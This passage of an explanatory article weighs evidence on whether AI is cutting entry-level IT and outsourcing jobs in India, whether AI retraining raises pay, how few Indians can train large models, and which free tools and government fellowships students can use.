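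Graduates struggled to find work long before chatbots. Their unemployment rate is 11.2 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for the whole workforce (Pokharna, 2026, *AI and the vanishing first job*).

### How much of the slowdown is due to AI?

Indian IT companies would probably be hiring cautiously even without AI. Demand for their services may not recover until the financial year that starts in April 2027, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). But AI may be partly causing the weak demand, if customers expect to pay less for work that AI speeds up.

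Managers in the industry do blame AI. In *AI and Jobs*, Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) surveyed 651 respondents at Indian IT firms and found that 65 per cent had reduced hiring since adopting AI, while 24 per cent had increased it. Over the previous two years, entry-level employment had fallen at 55 per cent of the firms and risen at 35 per cent. For mid-level jobs, more firms reported a rise (42 per cent) than a fall (25 per cent).

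OpenAI supported the survey, which found no evidence of large-scale job losses. Its results for beginners are less favorable to OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe. Still, the percentages are shares of firms, not jobs, and a manager may blame AI for cuts caused by a lost contract.

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) tries more directly to isolate the effect of AI. It covers 13 listed Indian IT companies from 2010 to 2025, scores each by how much of its work language models could affect, and tests whether hiring after 2022 slowed more at companies with higher scores. In the raw figures, annual net hiring at the most exposed companies fell from 8.3 to 3.1 per cent of staff, while hiring at engineering companies with low exposure stayed near 7.7 per cent.

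The statistical estimate is much weaker. After adjusting for fixed differences between companies and for years that were bad for everyone, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure is associated with about 0.4 percentage points less hiring, too small to distinguish from zero. When only the better-quality data are used, the estimate rises to about 3.9 points and is statistically significant. With 13 companies, a few unusual ones could produce either result. The engineering companies also serve different customers, so they may simply have had better years.

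Job losses in outsourcing are harder to attribute to weak demand. Ohnsorge's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2026) reports that South Asia's business-process outsourcing companies adopted AI quickly while their exports surged, yet younger workers with upper-middle skill levels lost jobs. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* reports that after ChatGPT's release, adverts for call-centre agents in the region fell 24 per cent relative to those for machine operators.

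The American data are better. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a national household survey up to September 2026. It takes the change in young people's employment in highly exposed jobs and subtracts the change in their employment in other jobs. It then subtracts the same difference for older workers, to remove anything that affected exposed jobs at every age. The result is −0.127, or a relative fall of about 12 per cent if the study measures employment in logarithms, as is usual. The number of young Americans in exposed jobs barely changed, and the relative fall arose because the comparison groups did better.

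A Stanford team led by Erik Brynjolfsson had found a similar gap of 13 per cent in American payroll records in 2025. The team compared workers within the same company, so a company's loss of customers should not by itself create the gap. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, by Liu, Wang and Yu, looked at 285 million American job adverts. Adverts for the occupations that AI could most easily replace fell by 12 per cent on average relative to others, and by 18 per cent in the third year after ChatGPT.

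*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews two objections to such results. One is that adverts for exposed jobs began to fall before ChatGPT, around the time the Federal Reserve started to raise interest rates sharply. The other is that any hiring freeze, whether or not AI caused it, shrinks the youngest group first, because workers aged 22 to 25 soon turn 26 and no new recruits replace them.

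AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in India, though nobody has measured by how much. Students should expect a first job to be harder to find, whatever the cause.

### Does retraining in AI pay?

Jobs in South Asia that require AI skills offer about 30 per cent more pay, and 5.8 per cent of Indian job adverts call for such skills. These figures are from the World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025), as reported in Visit In Rajasthan's *White-collar job listings see 20% drop due to AI*.

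Employers who ask for AI skills may pay more because they also want more experience or a better degree, so a graduate who earns ₹400,000 a year can't assume that a course will raise her pay to ₹520,000. To measure the training's own effect on pay, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not get it, ideally chosen by lottery. No published trial of AI retraining in India appears to have done this.

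The closest good evidence comes from four randomised trials in the United States of programmes that trained low-income people for growing industries, including IT. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed the trials and found that earnings rose by more than a tenth. But those programmes screened their applicants, taught them for months and worked closely with employers, and an online certificate usually involves none of this.

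Demand is at least moving in the direction Raghavan suggests. Sharma said hiring in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by around 16 per cent a year, while IT hiring overall had fallen by 3 per cent. But in *AI and Services-Led Growth*, Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023) studied Indian job adverts from before ChatGPT and found that workplaces that wanted more AI skills then advertised fewer non-AI jobs and offered less pay for those jobs. These findings give an individual good reason to retrain, but they don't suggest that there will be more work for everyone.

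Mishra and colleagues also asked firms which skills AI had made more valuable. Prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for a model) and other generative AI skills came first, at 68 per cent. But a student can learn to write decent prompts in a few weeks, and so can other applicants. The survey also found that 63 per cent of firms were moving towards people who combine AI or data skills with knowledge of a field, which is a better sign of which skills will last. A commerce student who can use a model to check accounts and spot its mistakes may therefore be better placed than one who only knows how to use the model.

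Programming is still worth learning. Firms reported rising demand for software developers, even though some said AI was making entry-level programming skills less useful. The difficulty for students is getting enough experience to become the mid-level developers firms want.

New recruits used to reset passwords, review simple contracts or write standard code, and through these routine tasks they gradually learned to judge harder cases. Deshmukh (2026), in *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*, reports that *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), a white paper from IIT Madras, warns that automation could remove this apprenticeship. Companies could have juniors supervise AI and correct its errors, or hire fewer juniors, and the white paper leaves open which they will do.

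Students also cannot count on employers to retrain them later. Only 4 per cent of surveyed firms had trained more than half their staff in AI in the previous year, and almost nine in ten had trained a quarter or fewer.

### How many Indians can train a large model?

There is no official count, but if each of the 12 large-model teams that the government supports has 20 to 50 people working on the training itself, the total is roughly 240 to 600. Fewer will have worked on a model of Sarvam 105B's size from start to finish, though Indian staff at foreign laboratories may add some more. For comparison, DeepSeek's report on its V3 model alone lists about 200 contributors.

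India has plenty of engineering students but few experienced model builders. Swaminathan reports in *Reimagining Education, Knowledge-skills Acquisition and Livelihoods for the Age of AI* that the country's 2,906 engineering colleges have 1.49 million places. Even at the high estimate, there is one experienced model builder for about every 2,500 places.

India has few jobs in which people can learn to train large models. Only 8 per cent of the firms that Mishra and colleagues surveyed said AI had increased their need for people who can run and maintain language models, and the researchers infer that few of the firms are investing in foundation models. Aggarwal's company Krutrim has already moved from models towards cloud services. A student who specialises in training large models is therefore preparing for a very small Indian job market, and may have to look for work abroad.

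Many Indian AI researchers do leave the country. MacroPolo, an American research group, traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In its 2019 sample, nearly all those with a first degree from India had gone abroad to study or work, while in 2022 about a fifth had stayed. These figures are the best available, but they cover published researchers rather than engineers and predate ChatGPT. The pull from abroad is probably still strong, since the share of job adverts mentioning AI skills was more than five times higher in rich countries than in middle-income ones in early 2025, according to Business Today (2026).

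Raghavan's career shows that leaving can help India if people return. After his doctorate in the United States, he became a vice-president at the chip-design software company Magma Design Automation. Around 2011 he offered to work on Aadhaar's biometric systems without pay, and he stayed for twelve years, according to Junior VC's *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India’s Intelligence Infrastructure?*. He was drawn by a national project he could not have worked on in California. However, few recent graduates can afford to work without pay, as he did.

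American policy may also keep some people at home. In September 2025 the US government announced a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the kind most Indian engineers use to work there. The June order on Anthropic's models then showed that even a job at an American laboratory doesn't guarantee a foreigner access to its newest model. Singh reported for TechCrunch that OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in India and are hiring. A graduate can now work for either without emigrating, although this helps Sarvam only if she later joins it.

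### What a student can use

Experimenting is the easiest part of Raghavan's advice to follow, because the materials are mostly free. Suppose a student in Nashik wants the farm advice line to understand callers from her district. She can download AI4Bharat's speech model IndicConformer and transcribed recordings from Project Vaani, if the project has covered a district where people speak similarly. She sets some recordings aside, counts the model's errors on them, trains it on the rest, and then counts the errors again.

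Fifty hours on an H100, including failed attempts, would cost her about ₹4,200 at the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised price. The mission gives researchers, students and fellows only 0.8 per cent of its computing subsidy, but she may not need to apply. Google's Kaggle website offers free use of a slower GPU for about 30 hours a week, and a small speech model will run on it.

Such a project would teach her to clean data, train a model and measure the result honestly, and an employer could check her work. Sarvam's published models and training recipes let her read about keeping thousands of GPUs running for weeks, but she would have to join a large team to practise it.

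The government also offers fellowships and laboratories:

- **IndiaAI fellowships.** The mission plans to support 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students. The first call, in 2024, required undergraduates and master's students to have marks of at least 80 per cent and a project in AI. The government has since opened the scheme to other subjects, including medicine and law. By July 2025 only a little over 200 students had received a fellowship. Applications for 2026–27 opened in October, according to Business Today's *IndiaAI Fellowship Programme opens for AY 2026 27* (2026).
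- **Data and AI labs.** The mission plans 570 of these, mostly in smaller cities, and had opened about 30 by autumn 2025. Their first courses prepare students to label and organise data.

The fellowships are generous in design but scarce. Even if all 8,000 undergraduate awards went to engineers, there would be one for every 186 places at engineering colleges. The labs may reach more people, including some who would never get into an IIT, but labelling data is the low-paid end of the trade Raghavan complains about. A student would do best to use such a course to enter the field and then move on quickly.

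### What students cannot change

Students who reskill are partly competing with each other for a limited number of jobs. TCS, Infosys and Wipro plan to hire about 52,500 freshers this year, or one for every 28 engineering places. An applicant who learns to use AI well may get a job that would have gone to someone else, but if every applicant does, the companies get better recruits without necessarily hiring more of them. Mishra and colleagues expect that cheaper software will eventually raise demand enough to create jobs. They may be right, since earlier technologies had this effect, but a student who graduates in 2027 will need work before that happens.

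Employers, colleges and the government control most of the rest. Employers decide whether a junior job still includes work that teaches judgement. Colleges decide what to examine, and a student at a weak college has little time to experiment if she must also memorise an outdated syllabus. The government decides who gets GPUs and under what conditions.

It could use those conditions to train people. If each of the 12 large-model builders had to take on 25 trainees a year in return for its subsidised GPUs, and let them work on real training runs, 300 people a year would gain the experience Raghavan says the country lacks. That could double India's present number of such people in one to two years.
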